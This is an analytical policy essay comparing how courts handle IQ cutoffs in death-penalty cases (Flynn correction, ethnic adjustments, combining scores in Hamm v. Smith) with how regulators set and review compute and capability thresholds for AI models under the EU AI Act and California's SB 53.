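Correcting for outdated norms can decide whether a prisoner gets any further hearing. *Review of IQ Scores Remains Part of Alabama's Standard* describes a prisoner, Ferguson, who scored 77 on the fourth Wechsler edition. After adjustment for outdated norms and measurement error, his 95 percent range ran from 69.4 to 78.4. Without the correction for outdated norms, the range would have started at about 73. With a correction of 1.2 points per decade, it would have started above 71. Under a rule like the one in *Hall*, the choice of rate would determine whether his score was close enough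 to the cutoff for a further hearing.

Courts can often avoid the issue, which may be one reason the split has lasted. Thomas would have won without a correction, and Byron Black, a prisoner in Tennessee, would have lost even with one. A federal appeals court held in 2017 that Black's childhood scores would stay above 70 after adjustments for both outdated norms and measurement error. Chief Judge Cole declined to join the part of Judge Boggs's opinion in *Byron Black v. Wayne Carpenter* that discussed the Flynn effect, because the result didn't depend on it.

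### Applying a group average to one person

Psychologists have argued mainly about whether a trend in the population justifies changing an individual's score. Leigh Hagan, Eric Drogin and Thomas Guilmette argued against doing so in a 2008 article, reprinted in a court filing for a Florida prisoner, Capital Collateral Regional Counsel's *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2022). They surveyed the directors of 358 doctoral programmes and received 89 replies, of which they analysed 57 in detail. About nine in ten of those 57 respondents never taught students to adjust scores for the Flynn effect, although 61 percent thought it moderately or very important to consider the effect when interpreting scores. Hagan and colleagues also pointed out that almost nobody proposed such adjustments outside death penalty cases, even though inflated scores would matter just as much for special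 education or disability benefits.

Mark Cunningham and Marc Tassé replied in *Looking to science rather than convention in adjusting IQ scores* that the survey supported at most a proposed guideline. Frank Gresham and Daniel Reschly went further in *Standard of practice and Flynn Effect testimony in death penalty cases*, arguing that failing to adjust a score invalidates it. Wright, Niland and colleagues (2010) argued in *Failure to Apply the Flynn Correction in Death Penalty Litigation* that if the effect is real, psychologists should correct for it.

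Flynn compared old norms to a town clock that nobody has reset. If the time on the clock decides who lives, the outcome depends on whether the clerk who should reset it is lazy or conscientious. This is a good reply to much of the objection, because an IQ score already compares one person with a group. Replacing the 1978 population with that of 1997 requires no assumption about how the prisoner's own ability has changed.

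Hagan and colleagues were right that the size of the correction is uncertain for any one person, since it may vary with ability and the kind of question. But this uncertainty adds little to the ordinary measurement error. Suppose the score of 74 has a standard error of 3 points and the 4.5-point correction has a standard error of 1.5. The combined standard error is √(3² + 1.5²), or about 3.4 points, which widens the 95 percent range around 69.5 by less than a point on each side. A court that refuses to correct the score because nobody knows the exact figure is in effect applying a correction of zero, which is almost certainly wrong for norms from the 1970s.

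### "Ethnic adjustments"

In some death penalty cases, prosecution experts have moved scores in the other direction. *IQ, “Ethnic Adjustments” and Atkins* (Sanger, 2015) describes cases in California and elsewhere in which they generally added 5 to 15 points to the scores of minority defendants. The experts reasoned that some ethnic groups have lower average scores, so a low score from a member of one of those groups was weaker evidence of disability. Adding 15 points turns a 65 into an 80, which makes a defendant who may be intellectually disabled eligible for execution.

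Like the Flynn correction, these adjustments use a group average to change one person's score. The clinical definition compares a person with the general population. The Flynn correction updates that comparison, but an ethnic adjustment replaces it with a comparison to the defendant's own group. Two men who gave identical answers on the same day could then get different scores because of their ethnicity, and one of them could be executed as a result.

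Sanger called the practice a logical and clinical fallacy. He also discussed the effects of childhood abuse, stress, poverty and trauma. If such hardship has impaired someone's thinking, a low score may be accurate, and adding points would hide a real disability. In 2020, California's Assembly Bill 2512 banned adjusting intelligence test results on the basis of race, ethnicity, national origin or socioeconomic status.

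By inference, the same reasoning applies when a developer asks a regulator to judge a small model only against other small models. If the model can help a novice make a weapon, how it compares with other models of its size doesn't matter.

### Two kinds of drift in a compute threshold

A compute threshold has no norms, but developers can do more with 10²⁵ FLOP now than they could in 2023. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent range of 5 to 14 months. The table shows how much compute a model would need at those rates to match one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP three years earlier.

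| Time for the required compute to halve | Compute needed three years later |
|---|---|
| 5 months | 6.8 × 10²² FLOP |
| 8 months | 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 14 months | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

At the middle rate, efficiency gains exceed the European Commission's 30 percent tolerance for compute estimates in about three months. The current rate may be faster, since METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in late 2026 as in the preceding years. Developers can also derive a small model from a larger one. Besides distillation, Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* mentions *pruning*, which removes parts of a model, and *quantization*, which stores its parameters less precisely.

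The other drift comes from growing budgets, which push more models over the line. Epoch AI, a research group, had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass that line within months. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model to pass the American line of 10²⁶. Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so the number would double about every 13 months. She argues that lawmakers meant to cover only a handful of systems.

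Efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold, and growing budgets are a reason to raise it. Efficiency gains are the more serious problem, because a competently trained model at 10²⁵ FLOP is more capable today than one trained with the same compute in 2023. If the 2023 model was dangerous enough to need an evaluation, today's model needs one too, regardless of how many others have also crossed the threshold.

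A regulator therefore needs a better reason to raise a threshold than the length of the list. One possible reason is experience. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, expect governments to eventually become confident that some large models pose few or manageable risks, and to want to remove the duties on those models. Another possible reason is that the law was meant to cover only the leading models. This is largely true of the AI Act, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

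### Fixed lines and lines that follow the frontier

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, but it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has them. As the leading models improve, this presumption becomes wrong for more and more of the models it covers, and their developers have to contest it one by one. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because efficiency gains make it increasingly hard to track a fixed level of capability with compute. Such a threshold would have to rise as the most advanced models improve.

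A relative line keeps the regulator's workload steady and spares developers who are far behind, but the danger can grow without any more models coming under the rules. Suppose a law covers the ten most advanced models. In its first year, three models can help a novice build a biological weapon, and the law covers all three. Three years later, 60 models can do so, and the law covers only ten of them.

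The gap between the compute needed to train a dangerous model and the regulatory threshold can widen quickly. In the next table, reaching a dangerous level of capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP in the first year, and training methods then become three times as efficient each year. The largest training run starts at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and grows fourfold each year, and the relative threshold is set at one-fifth of that run.

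| Years later | Compute at which danger begins | Fixed line | Relative line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁶ |

After three years, the fixed line is 27 times too high to catch the smallest dangerous models, and the relative line is about 1,700 times too high. These figures depend on assumed growth rates, but a relative line will miss more dangerous models than a fixed one as long as the largest runs keep growing.

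The IQ cutoff is also relative, but the consequences are milder than for a relative AI threshold. When its norms are current, the cutoff always covers the same share of the population. A man whose ability stays the same can therefore fall below it as everyone else improves, which gives him protection. Under a relative AI threshold, an unchanged model can lose its safeguards because newer models have overtaken it.

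Capability thresholds based on uplift can unintentionally become relative to the models already available. Suppose that in a first uplift trial, 10 percent of people succeed at a dangerous task without AI and 30 percent succeed with a new model, an uplift of 20 points. A few years later, the comparison group can use freely available older models and 35 percent succeed, while 45 percent succeed with the newest model. The measured uplift has halved to 10 points, although more people can now carry out the task. The smaller figure is the right one for judging how much harm a single release would add, but a policy based only on uplift could allow a long series of small increases in capability. Developers should report both success rates along with the difference.

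A regulator could combine relative and fixed thresholds, covering a model if it was among the most advanced or if it exceeded a set level of dangerous capability. The relative threshold would cover leading models whose risks nobody yet understands. The fixed threshold would keep covering older and smaller models until there was evidence that their abilities were harmless or that defences had improved.

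### Reviewing the line

Article 51(3) of the AI Act allows the Commission to update the compute threshold as technology develops, through a form of secondary legislation called a delegated act. The Act gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for an update. The Commission appears not to have used this power by early December 2026. Bertuzzi reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. A regulation amending the AI Act took effect on July 27. The law firm Steptoe lists later deadlines for high-risk systems and a new ban on AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent, but no change to the compute threshold. The Commission therefore began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models in August with a threshold from 2023.

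California's SB 53 requires an annual reassessment, but the Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition, and the legislature would have to pass another law to adopt it. This protects developers from sudden changes by an agency, but the number could stay the same for years after the department has advised changing it.

Arnold and Bernardo write that updating may be the most important element of an AI law, since a law without it may soon stop covering the systems its drafters had in mind. They name three obstacles: companies fear surprises, legislators fear that an agency will extend its own reach, and state agencies may lack the expertise. Their proposed remedies include reviews at fixed intervals, a named body with enough staff and data, and a purpose clause that limits what an update can do. The clause could, for example, restrict updates to the most advanced models or those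 that substantially increase a particular risk. They would also let the agency act between scheduled reviews when necessary.

The review interval matters because a threshold can become badly outdated between reviews. If efficiency triples each year, a threshold is off by a factor of three after one year, nine after two and 27 after three. At that rate, an agency should review the threshold at least once a year. It should also be able to act when a much smaller model matches one that is already covered.

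A legislature could avoid reviews by writing a rate into the law, such as halving the threshold every eight months. But a fixed rate can become outdated, as the Flynn correction shows. Psychologists settled on 3 IQ points per decade, and the official advice stayed the same even after the rate apparently fell to 1.2. An error in the rate would do much more damage with AI, because after three years, halving times of 5 and 14 months give thresholds that differ by a factor of about 25.

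Retesting is safer, much as the Texas court preferred a new IQ test to subtracting points from an old score. At each review, the regulator could give a secret set of dangerous tasks to recent models of different sizes and find the smallest amount of training compute with which a model now reaches the level of concern. It would have to keep the tasks and the standard of elicitation constant between reviews, or it could mistake a change in the test for a change in the models.

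Even accurate reviews cannot keep a compute threshold useful indefinitely. At the middle efficiency estimate, a European threshold set to capture models as capable as a 2023 model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would now be about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP. That is only about four times the 10²³ FLOP that the Commission uses to judge whether a model is general-purpose, so the extra duties would reach a large share of general-purpose models, including many with no dangerous abilities. Before the threshold falls that far, the Commission would do better to keep the compute threshold for the largest models and use its power to designate smaller ones based on what they can do. Similarly, Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop and regularly update a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks.

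## Combining several test results

Two scores on current scales can still differ. Joseph Smith took five full IQ tests between 1979 and 2017 and scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. Courts have to weigh such scores together. AI regulators may face this problem more often than courts, because a developer can run dozens of tests on each new model.

### *Hamm v. Smith*

Smith took the first two tests at school. The 72 came from a psychologist who tested him for his trial in 1998. When a federal judge later considered his claim, each side hired an expert to test him again. Smith's expert got the 78 and the state's expert got the 74, so each expert's score was more useful to the other side. According to the Criminal Justice Legal Foundation, which supported Alabama, the 95 percent ranges of four of the five tests include 70.

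In 2021 the judge called it a "close case". She was not confident that Smith's lowest score, 72, was an outlier, so she considered how he coped with everyday life and found him intellectually disabled. The federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2023 because the error range of that score reached down to 69.

The Supreme Court set that ruling aside in 2024 and asked the appeals court to clarify whether it had treated that low end as decisive. That November, the appeals court ruled for Smith again and said it had used a "holistic approach", which meant reading the five scores together and in light of the experts' testimony.

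Alabama asked the Supreme Court a second time to review the case. The Court turned down both questions Alabama proposed and instead took one from the federal government, on whether and how courts may consider the cumulative effect of several IQ scores. On May 21, 2026, it dismissed the case as "improvidently granted", meaning it should not have agreed to hear it. The order gave no reasons, left the ruling for Smith in place, and did not answer the question.

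Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, gave her own reasons in an opinion published with the U.S. Supreme Court's order. Even Alabama accepted that the Constitution requires no single formula. It suggested that courts could use the median, the average, a composite, the overlap of the error ranges or the highest score. But none of the three experts who testified had used any of these methods to combine Smith's scores, and Alabama had never asked the lower courts to require one. Sotomayor also found no disagreement among lower courts for the Supreme Court to resolve.

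Justice Alito, dissenting with three colleagues, replied that Smith had to prove an IQ of 70 or below, so Alabama did not need to supply a formula. He also objected that the holistic approach has no stopping point. At the hearing, Smith's lawyer first accepted that enough high scores could outweigh a single 71, then suggested that any error range reaching below 70 calls for more evidence. When asked when scores alone would be enough, the lawyer said only that Smith was "not in the same time zone" as a defendant whose scores would be.

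### Composite, median and expert judgment

Alito described three methods that he considered reasonable:

- **Composite.** An expert treats the tests as parts of one larger test and calculates a single score with its own standard error. A court may reject the claim unless the range around that score includes 70 or below.
- **Median.** If the prisoner cannot supply the data for a composite, the court takes the middle score. This is suitable when the 95 percent ranges of all the scores overlap, as Smith's do.
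- **Central tendency.** An expert judges where the scores cluster.

As Alito described the methods, only the composite comes with a margin of error. A court using the median would compare Smith's 74 directly with 70. This is uncomfortably close to what Florida did in *Hall*, although the median of several scores is more reliable than a single score. A prisoner could therefore lose his margin of error just because his old tests lack published data.

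The composite also usually favours the state less than the average does. Smith's scores average 74.6, but his composite is about 73.5 or 72.3, depending on how closely the tests correlate. Few people expect this. In *Beyond Simple Averaging*, Weber, Becker and colleagues (2026) gave a case with three IQ scores to 75 people who knew the IQ scale, most of them psychology students. Fifty-eight averaged the scores, and none reported allowing for the correlations between the tests.

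The American Psychological Association (APA, 2025) used a decathlon to explain the effect to the Supreme Court. An athlete who comes second to last in every event will probably finish last overall, because whoever finishes last in one event usually does better in others. An IQ score is also a kind of ranking. Fewer people score 75 or below on all five tests than on any one of them, so someone who scores that low on all five ranks lower than a single 75 suggests.

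The same point explains the formula. When tests do not correlate perfectly, people's averages over several tests spread less widely than their scores on one test. An average of 74.6 is therefore further from 100, measured in standard deviations, than a single score of 74.6. For equally weighted tests on the IQ scale, the formula that Weber and colleagues give simplifies to:

composite = 100 − (100 − mean) / √((1 + (*t* − 1)*r*) / *t*)

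*t* is the number of tests and *r* is the average correlation between them. With five tests and a correlation of 0.8, the square root is 0.917. Smith's average is 25.4 points below 100. Dividing 25.4 by 0.917 gives 27.7, so the composite is 27.7 points below 100, or 72.3. With a correlation of 0.9, the composite is 73.5.

If each test has a reliability of 0.96, the composite's standard error is:

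15 × √(0.04 / (1 + (*t* − 1)*r*))

This gives about 1.5 points at a correlation of 0.8 and 1.4 at 0.9, roughly half the 3 points of a single test. Here are Smith's five scores under each rule:

| Method | Result | 95 percent range | Does it include 70? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score, less one standard error | 69 | Not used | Yes |
| Median | 74 | None in Alito's version | No |
| Mean, treating errors as independent | 74.6 | 72.0 to 77.2 | No |
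| Overlap of the five ranges | 72 to 78 | Not used | No |
| Highest score | 78 | 72 to 83 | No |
| Composite, correlation 0.9 | 73.5 | 70.8 to 76.3 | No |
| Composite, correlation 0.8 | 72.3 | 69.4 to 75.2 | Yes |

The composite's range includes 70 if the correlation is below about 0.84. The result therefore depends on the correlation, which nobody had presented to the trial judge.

### Finding the correlation

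The composite method comes from the psychologist Joel Schneider, whose work the *Hall* majority cited. Scheidegger (2025), in *Brief Amicus Curiae of the Criminal Justice Legal Foundation*, applied Schneider's spreadsheet to Smith's scores. For the two newest scores, he used a published correlation of 0.90 and got an estimated true score of 75.7. The formula above gives 75.4 because it omits Schneider's adjustment for the composite's imperfect reliability, which moves the composite slightly towards 100. Applying that adjustment to all five scores raises the range by about a quarter of a point and lowers the correlation at which 70 comes inside the range from 0.84 to about 0.82.

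Scheidegger found a published correlation of 0.88 between the childhood and adult tests that Smith took in the last century, but no published correlation between those tests and the two recent ones. He therefore calculated two composites, with a 95 percent range of 70 to 77 for the three older tests and 72 to 79 for the two newer ones.

Smith's five tests form ten pairs, six of which join an old test to a new one. If the other four pairs have correlations like the published figures, the range includes 70 when the six old-new pairs correlate at less than about 0.81. A correlation that low is plausible for tests taken some 30 years apart, though nobody has measured it. Sotomayor's argument that the record was too thin is therefore stronger than it first appears. If an appeals court had ordered the trial judge to use a composite, the experts would still have had to argue over the correlation.

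The dispute would matter mainly for whether Smith got a further hearing. Even at a correlation of 0.8, the chance that his true IQ is 70 or below is only about 6 percent, and the composite score would drop to 70 only if the correlation fell to about 0.65. Without other evidence, no reasonable combination of these scores shows that his IQ is more likely than not 70 or below.

Psychologists disagree about how settled the method is. In its brief, the APA called it scientifically accepted and said that averaging the scores or picking the highest or lowest is unsound. But McGrew (2025), a psychologist who advised on the brief, reports that Schneider did too, so the APA's approval is not an independent check. Scheidegger, writing in support of Alabama, found no published discussion confirming or disputing the use of Schneider's method for this purpose. Weber and colleagues have since tested their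 formula in 10,000 simulated scenarios, and its error never exceeded 0.3 points. This confirms the arithmetic when the correlations are known, but doesn't help a court that doesn't know them.

Scheidegger also tried a Bayesian calculation, which starts with an estimate of Smith's IQ and updates it after each test. He started with the general population, whose average is 100, and ended with an estimate of 74.9 and a standard error of 1.15. The probability that Smith's true IQ would round to 70 or below was 0.01 percent. Starting from 70 instead made almost no difference.

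That probability depends on treating the five errors as independent. If practice and outdated norms had together raised the scores by 3 points on average, the estimate would fall to 71.9 and the probability would rise from 0.01 to about 11 percent. Using five tests reduces the errors that differ between them but not the errors they share, so a court should correct each score for known problems before combining the scores.

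### Why one low score is a bad rule

Alito criticized the 2023 ruling using the example of an imaginary prisoner who takes a test every year from first through twelfth grade. Five of his scores are 100, five are in the 90s, one is in the 80s and one is 71, on a test with a standard error of 3. Anyone would treat the 71 as a fluke, but its error range reaches down to 68, so under the appeals court's reasoning a judge could not reject the prisoner's claim on the scores alone.

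The problem is that the lowest of several scores tends to fall as the number of tests grows. If the tests have a standard error of 3 and independent errors, a man whose true IQ is 76 qualifies under this rule whenever he scores 73 or lower on any of them.

| Number of tests | Chance that at least one score qualifies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 percent |
| 5 | 58 percent |
| 12 | 87 percent |

If a defendant's IQ is above 70, extra tests should make a court more certain of that. Under the one-low-score rule, they instead make him more likely to qualify, which gives his lawyers a reason to keep testing him.

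Relying on the highest score has the opposite fault. A man whose true IQ is 68 has about a 25 percent chance of scoring above 70 on one test and a 77 percent chance of doing so at least once in five. Alito thought higher scores are usually better evidence of ability. Weak effort may explain some low scores, but the highest of five is also the one most likely to have benefited from luck. The overlap method has a milder version of this fault, because the test whose range has the highest lower end sets the bottom of the overlap. For Smith, that is the test on which he scored 78.

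### When any one of many tests can trigger duties

The comparison with AI is again an inference, with the direction reversed. Under a policy in which a high score on any one test triggers safeguards, the highest result decides. Suppose a developer runs 12 tests with independent errors on a model that is truly under every line, and each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging it. The chance that at least one test does so is:

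1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46 percent

If each of 30 tests has a 5 percent chance of error and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 79 percent. If the errors tend to occur together, perhaps because one faulty grader marked every test, the chance is lower, but it cannot fall below the 5 percent for a single test.

Such a policy also gives developers a reason to run fewer tests, since each test adds a chance of a false trigger. The policy should therefore specify which tests count, so that more thorough developers don't have more false triggers.

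Alito's objection applies only in part. The prisoner's twelve tests all measured general intelligence, so the eleven higher scores were evidence that the 71 was too low. If a developer's twelve tests cover different dangers, eleven low scores are only weak evidence against a high twelfth score, because a model that is poor at hacking may still be good at virology. In that case, a policy that responds to any one high score has the right structure, and only its error rate needs fixing.

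One remedy is to raise the score at which each test triggers the duties. To keep the overall chance of a false trigger at 5 percent, each of the 12 tests can have a false-trigger rate of only about 0.43 percent. But raising the score also makes each test more likely to miss a dangerous model. Suppose each test has 100 independent tasks, and a safe model succeeds at 40 percent of them. A 5 percent false-trigger rate per test requires a threshold of about 48 percent, while a 0.43 percent rate requires about 53 percent. A model with a true success rate of 50 percent on one dangerous ability would reach the lower threshold on that test about 65 percent of the time, but the higher one only 28 percent.

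Confirming a high result with a second test works better. Suppose the developer keeps the starting score at 48 percent but gives any model that reaches it a fresh test of 400 tasks in the same ability, and duties apply only if the model scores at least 45 percent on that second test. The safe model would then face duties by chance in only about 1 percent of cases, even with 12 separate abilities tested. The chance of catching the dangerous model would barely change, at about 64 percent. A regulator who wants to catch more could lower the first score, but this would require more confirmation tests.

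### Why an average can hide a dangerous ability

Averaging the 12 tests would reduce random error, but it would answer a different question. Imagine a model with these success rates, under a policy with a line at 50 percent:

| Test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 80 percent |
| Chemical weapons | 30 percent |
| Cyberattacks | 30 percent |
| Automated AI research | 20 percent |
| Average | 40 percent |

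A model's average score across tests can fall below the threshold even if it succeeds at most of the biology tasks. Being bad at hacking does not make it less useful to someone who wants to make a pathogen. A developer could also lower the average by adding tests that its model is bound to fail.

A full IQ score averages several skills, which suits a legal category that concerns general intellectual functioning. Experts still examine the scores for individual skills. In Smith's case, the state's expert took uneven scores on the parts of one test as a sign of a learning disability rather than an intellectual disability. With AI, a capability that is out of line with the others may be the whole reason for testing.

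Some dangers require several abilities at once. If a model must complete all three steps of an attack alone, and the steps are independent, its chance of finishing is the product of its chances at each step. At 50 percent per step, it would finish about one time in eight, so using the average of 50 percent would overstate the danger. But if an attacker can already do two of the steps, the danger depends on the model's score on the third. A developer therefore has to describe the attack before deciding how to combine the scores.

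### Pooling tests of the same ability

When two tests measure the same ability, combining their results gives a more precise estimate. Suppose a model solves 46 of 100 tasks on one test of laboratory troubleshooting and 52 of 100 on another of similar difficulty. Its combined score is 98 of 200, or 49 percent, and the 95 percent confidence interval narrows from about 10 percentage points either side to about 7.

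These success rates do not need the correction that lowers Smith's composite, because a rate such as 49 percent is a share of tasks, whereas an IQ score shows where a person ranks in a population. The correction would become relevant if a regulator scored a model by its rank among other models on each test.

Before pooling, the developer should check that the results are compatible. The difference between 46 and 52 percent is smaller than its standard error of about 7 points. If the second result had been 70 percent, the gap would be more than three standard errors, and the pooled figure of 58 percent would describe neither test well. The tests might differ in difficulty, or one might have leaked into the training data. Weber and colleagues warn that a composite is hard to interpret when its tests measure different things.

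### Indices that merge many benchmarks

Epoch AI combines tests on a much larger scale. Its Epoch Capabilities Index merges the results of many benchmarks into one number for each model. The index has to handle missing scores, because older models were never tested on the newest benchmarks and newer models get nearly everything right on the oldest.

Indices like this link benchmarks through the models that took more than one of them. A typical model of the scores is:

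*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*p* is the expected score, *C* is the AI model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* determines how steeply scores rise with capability. A computer estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, choosing the values that best fit the known scores. If *a* is 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 would score about 73 percent on a benchmark with a difficulty of 120 and 27 percent on one with a difficulty of 140. Either score would give the same capability estimate, so the index can compare two models that have never taken the same benchmark.

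Linking results from different tests adds its own error. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined the seven systems that had results on both the old and new versions of METR's task set. A doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, with a 95 percent range of 2.0 to 2.6. The uncertainty grows with each doubling, so three doublings on the old version could mean anything from an 8-fold to an 18-fold increase on the new one. A company that had set a capability threshold on the old version could be wrong by a factor of two when it converted the threshold to the new one.

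The choice of scale can matter even more. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. The slope of the line relating the two sets of scores was 0.98 on a logistic scale, 1.31 in plain percentages and 1.98 on a logarithmic scale. The two tests also differ in content, so there may be no single correct conversion. Costa estimates that detecting a 10 percent departure from a simple shift between two benchmarks would take about 23 to 31 systems tested on both, if the data were otherwise similar.

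Every model tested only on the new benchmark has the same linking error. If a score has a standard error of 3 points from the tasks and 2 from the link, the total is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6. Adding tasks might cut the task error to 1 point, but the total would still be about 2.2. To reduce the linking error, testers have to run old models on the new benchmark, including some with scores near the threshold.

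An index also rests on the assumption that one underlying capability explains most results. That assumption is reasonable for comparing overall progress, and an index could help the European Commission decide which models match the most advanced ones. But an index is a poor basis for ruling out a particular danger, because a model that is unusually good at virology would get an ordinary score if the index consisted mainly of mathematics and coding tests.

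As a rule of thumb, a regulator should pool results only from tests that measure the same ability. Correlated scores are not enough to show this. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so biology and hacking scores will rise together across generations of models even if they reflect separate abilities. A more useful check is to compare models of similar overall capability, or to train one model further in biology and see whether its hacking improves. If the scores still move together, the tests may be measuring one ability.

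## Further evidence, burden of proof and who decides

Even carefully combined scores are sometimes too close to a threshold to settle the matter. In an IQ case, the court then has to consider how the prisoner copes with everyday life. The result may depend on who has the burden of proof, how strong the proof must be, and who judges the evidence.

### Evidence about daily life

Under *Hall*, a prisoner whose score is within the margin of error can present medical histories, behavioural records, school reports and testimony about his past behaviour and family. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamm* opinions, the judge in Joseph Smith's case considered his school records and testimony from Smith, his relatives and the experts. Smith had failed to maintain a bank account and had difficulty buying groceries. But his own expert measured his reading at an 11th-grade level and admitted this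 was "not consistent" with intellectual disability.

In *Moore*, the Supreme Court warned against putting too much weight on a prisoner's strengths or relying on lay stereotypes of disability. Someone may read well and still be unable to live alone. By analogy, an AI model's weaknesses should not offset a dangerous ability.

### Whether an IQ "could be" 70 or is 70

Alabama required Smith to prove that he more likely than not met each part of its definition. The judge found that he had, partly because his problems in daily life were severe enough that his "actual functioning" was lower than his scores suggested.

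Justice Alito objected that a finding that Smith's IQ "could be" 70 did not prove that it was. He added that if *Moore* kept courts from using depression to raise an IQ estimate, a judge could hardly use grocery shopping to lower one. Justice Sotomayor replied that the judge had not lowered any score. In her view, the error ranges justified looking at more evidence, and the evidence as a whole proved that Smith's intellectual functioning was far below average.

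Suppose the only question is whether Smith's true IQ is 70 or below. Based on the composite score most favourable to him, the chance is about 6 percent, or odds of 1 to 16. To make the odds even, the evidence about his daily life would have to be 16 times as likely for a man at or below 70 as for a man above it. Trouble with groceries and bank accounts is probably much weaker evidence than that, because many people with an IQ of 73 have such trouble too.

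Alito is therefore right if the first part of the definition depends only on a number. Sotomayor is right if the number is only evidence of how well someone reasons, which is closer to how clinicians see it. The drawback of her reading is that the same facts about daily life help to prove both low intelligence and poor adaptive functioning, so the two parts of the definition are no longer fully separate tests.

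Alito's fear of a contest between experts was also reasonable. The judge doubted some of the state expert's testimony because the expert had contradicted it in earlier cases. An appeals court can overturn a finding like hers only if it is clearly wrong.

Deciding by the score alone would also produce mistakes. Even with a standard error of 1.5 points, about the size for Smith's composite, a man whose true IQ is 69 would score above 70 one time in four. Competing expert testimony is worthwhile that close to the cutoff, where the score is weak evidence of which side he is on. Further away, it mostly adds expense and makes the outcome more random, so courts need a stated distance from the cutoff beyond which the scores are enough.

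Another advantage of a contest is that both sides have experts, whereas usually only one side does when an AI company assesses its own model.

### Further evidence about a model

By inference, a second inquiry for AI would look at what a model does outside its scored tests.

| Evidence | What it can add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model | A success reveals a working method | A failure may mean the experts ran out of time |
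| Uplift trials | A direct measure of how much the model helps people | Small trials leave a very wide range |
| Evidence from real use | What people actually get the model to do | It mostly arrives after release |
| Incident records | Harm that has really happened | Serious incidents are rare |

The weight of any such evidence depends on how much more likely it is if the model is dangerous than if it is safe. If a dangerous model would lead to one serious incident a year on average, it would still have a 78 percent chance of having none in its first three months. A clean three-month record is therefore almost as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one, and a developer should get very little credit for it.

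Staff opinion is another possible source of evidence, but its weaknesses can be hard to see from outside. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on a staff survey to help show that automated AI research posed little risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that 16 people responded. METR (2026) criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Even if all 16 respondents had given the same answer, as many as 17 percent of a much larger staff might have disagreed, at 95 percent confidence.

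### Rebutting the European presumption

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed procedure for contesting a threshold. A developer whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP can argue, when it notifies the European Commission, that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models). The developer must produce the evidence for this.

The Commission asks for the model's actual or forecast benchmark results. It also strongly advises developers to describe anything else that affects capability, including the model's design, size, training data and the tools it is expected to use. A developer may have to notify the Commission before training starts, so its best evidence may be a forecast from smaller models, which has its own error.

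A developer can rebut the presumption only with arguments "manifestly calling into question" whether the model matches the most advanced ones. This standard is hard to translate into a probability. It could require only an obvious doubt, or something close to proof. As the leading models improve, the same benchmark results could fail to rebut the presumption one year and succeed the next.

Safeguards do not count as a reason for exemption. The Commission reasons that a model with safeguards still poses risks that its developer must keep assessing and reducing. This is sensible, because otherwise a developer could use its existing safeguards to escape the duty to maintain them.

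Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send a draft decision and let the developer respond. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when the developer learns of the decision. The developer must notify again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

Below the threshold, the Commission must show that a model belongs with the most advanced ones. It can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The developer's duties begin when it learns of the designation. The burden then shifts to the developer, who must wait at least six months to request a reassessment and must give "objective, detailed and new reasons". A developer who thinks the Commission misread the original evidence would need another route, such as a court challenge.

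The Commission also has ways to get evidence that a developer would prefer to withhold. Stan reports that it can fine a company simply for refusing a request for information.

### How the burden decides close cases

A policy with a threshold at a 50 percent success rate could require safeguards unless the developer shows that the capability is absent, or only once a regulator shows that it is present. The table compares these two rules using the same results from 100 independent tasks, assuming that all true success rates were equally likely before the test.

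| Score | Chance that the model is over the line | Either burden, "more likely than not" | Developer must show absence, 95 percent sure | Regulator must show presence, 95 percent sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 2 percent | No safeguards | No safeguards | No safeguards |
| 46 percent | 21 percent | No safeguards | Safeguards | No safeguards |
| 52 percent | 66 percent | Safeguards | Safeguards | No safeguards |
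| 60 percent | 98 percent | Safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards |

If the standard is "more likely than not", the burden of proof matters only when the evidence is exactly balanced. With a stricter standard, it decides every case with a score between about 42 and 58 percent. A policy that names who must prove the case but not how convincingly is therefore incomplete.

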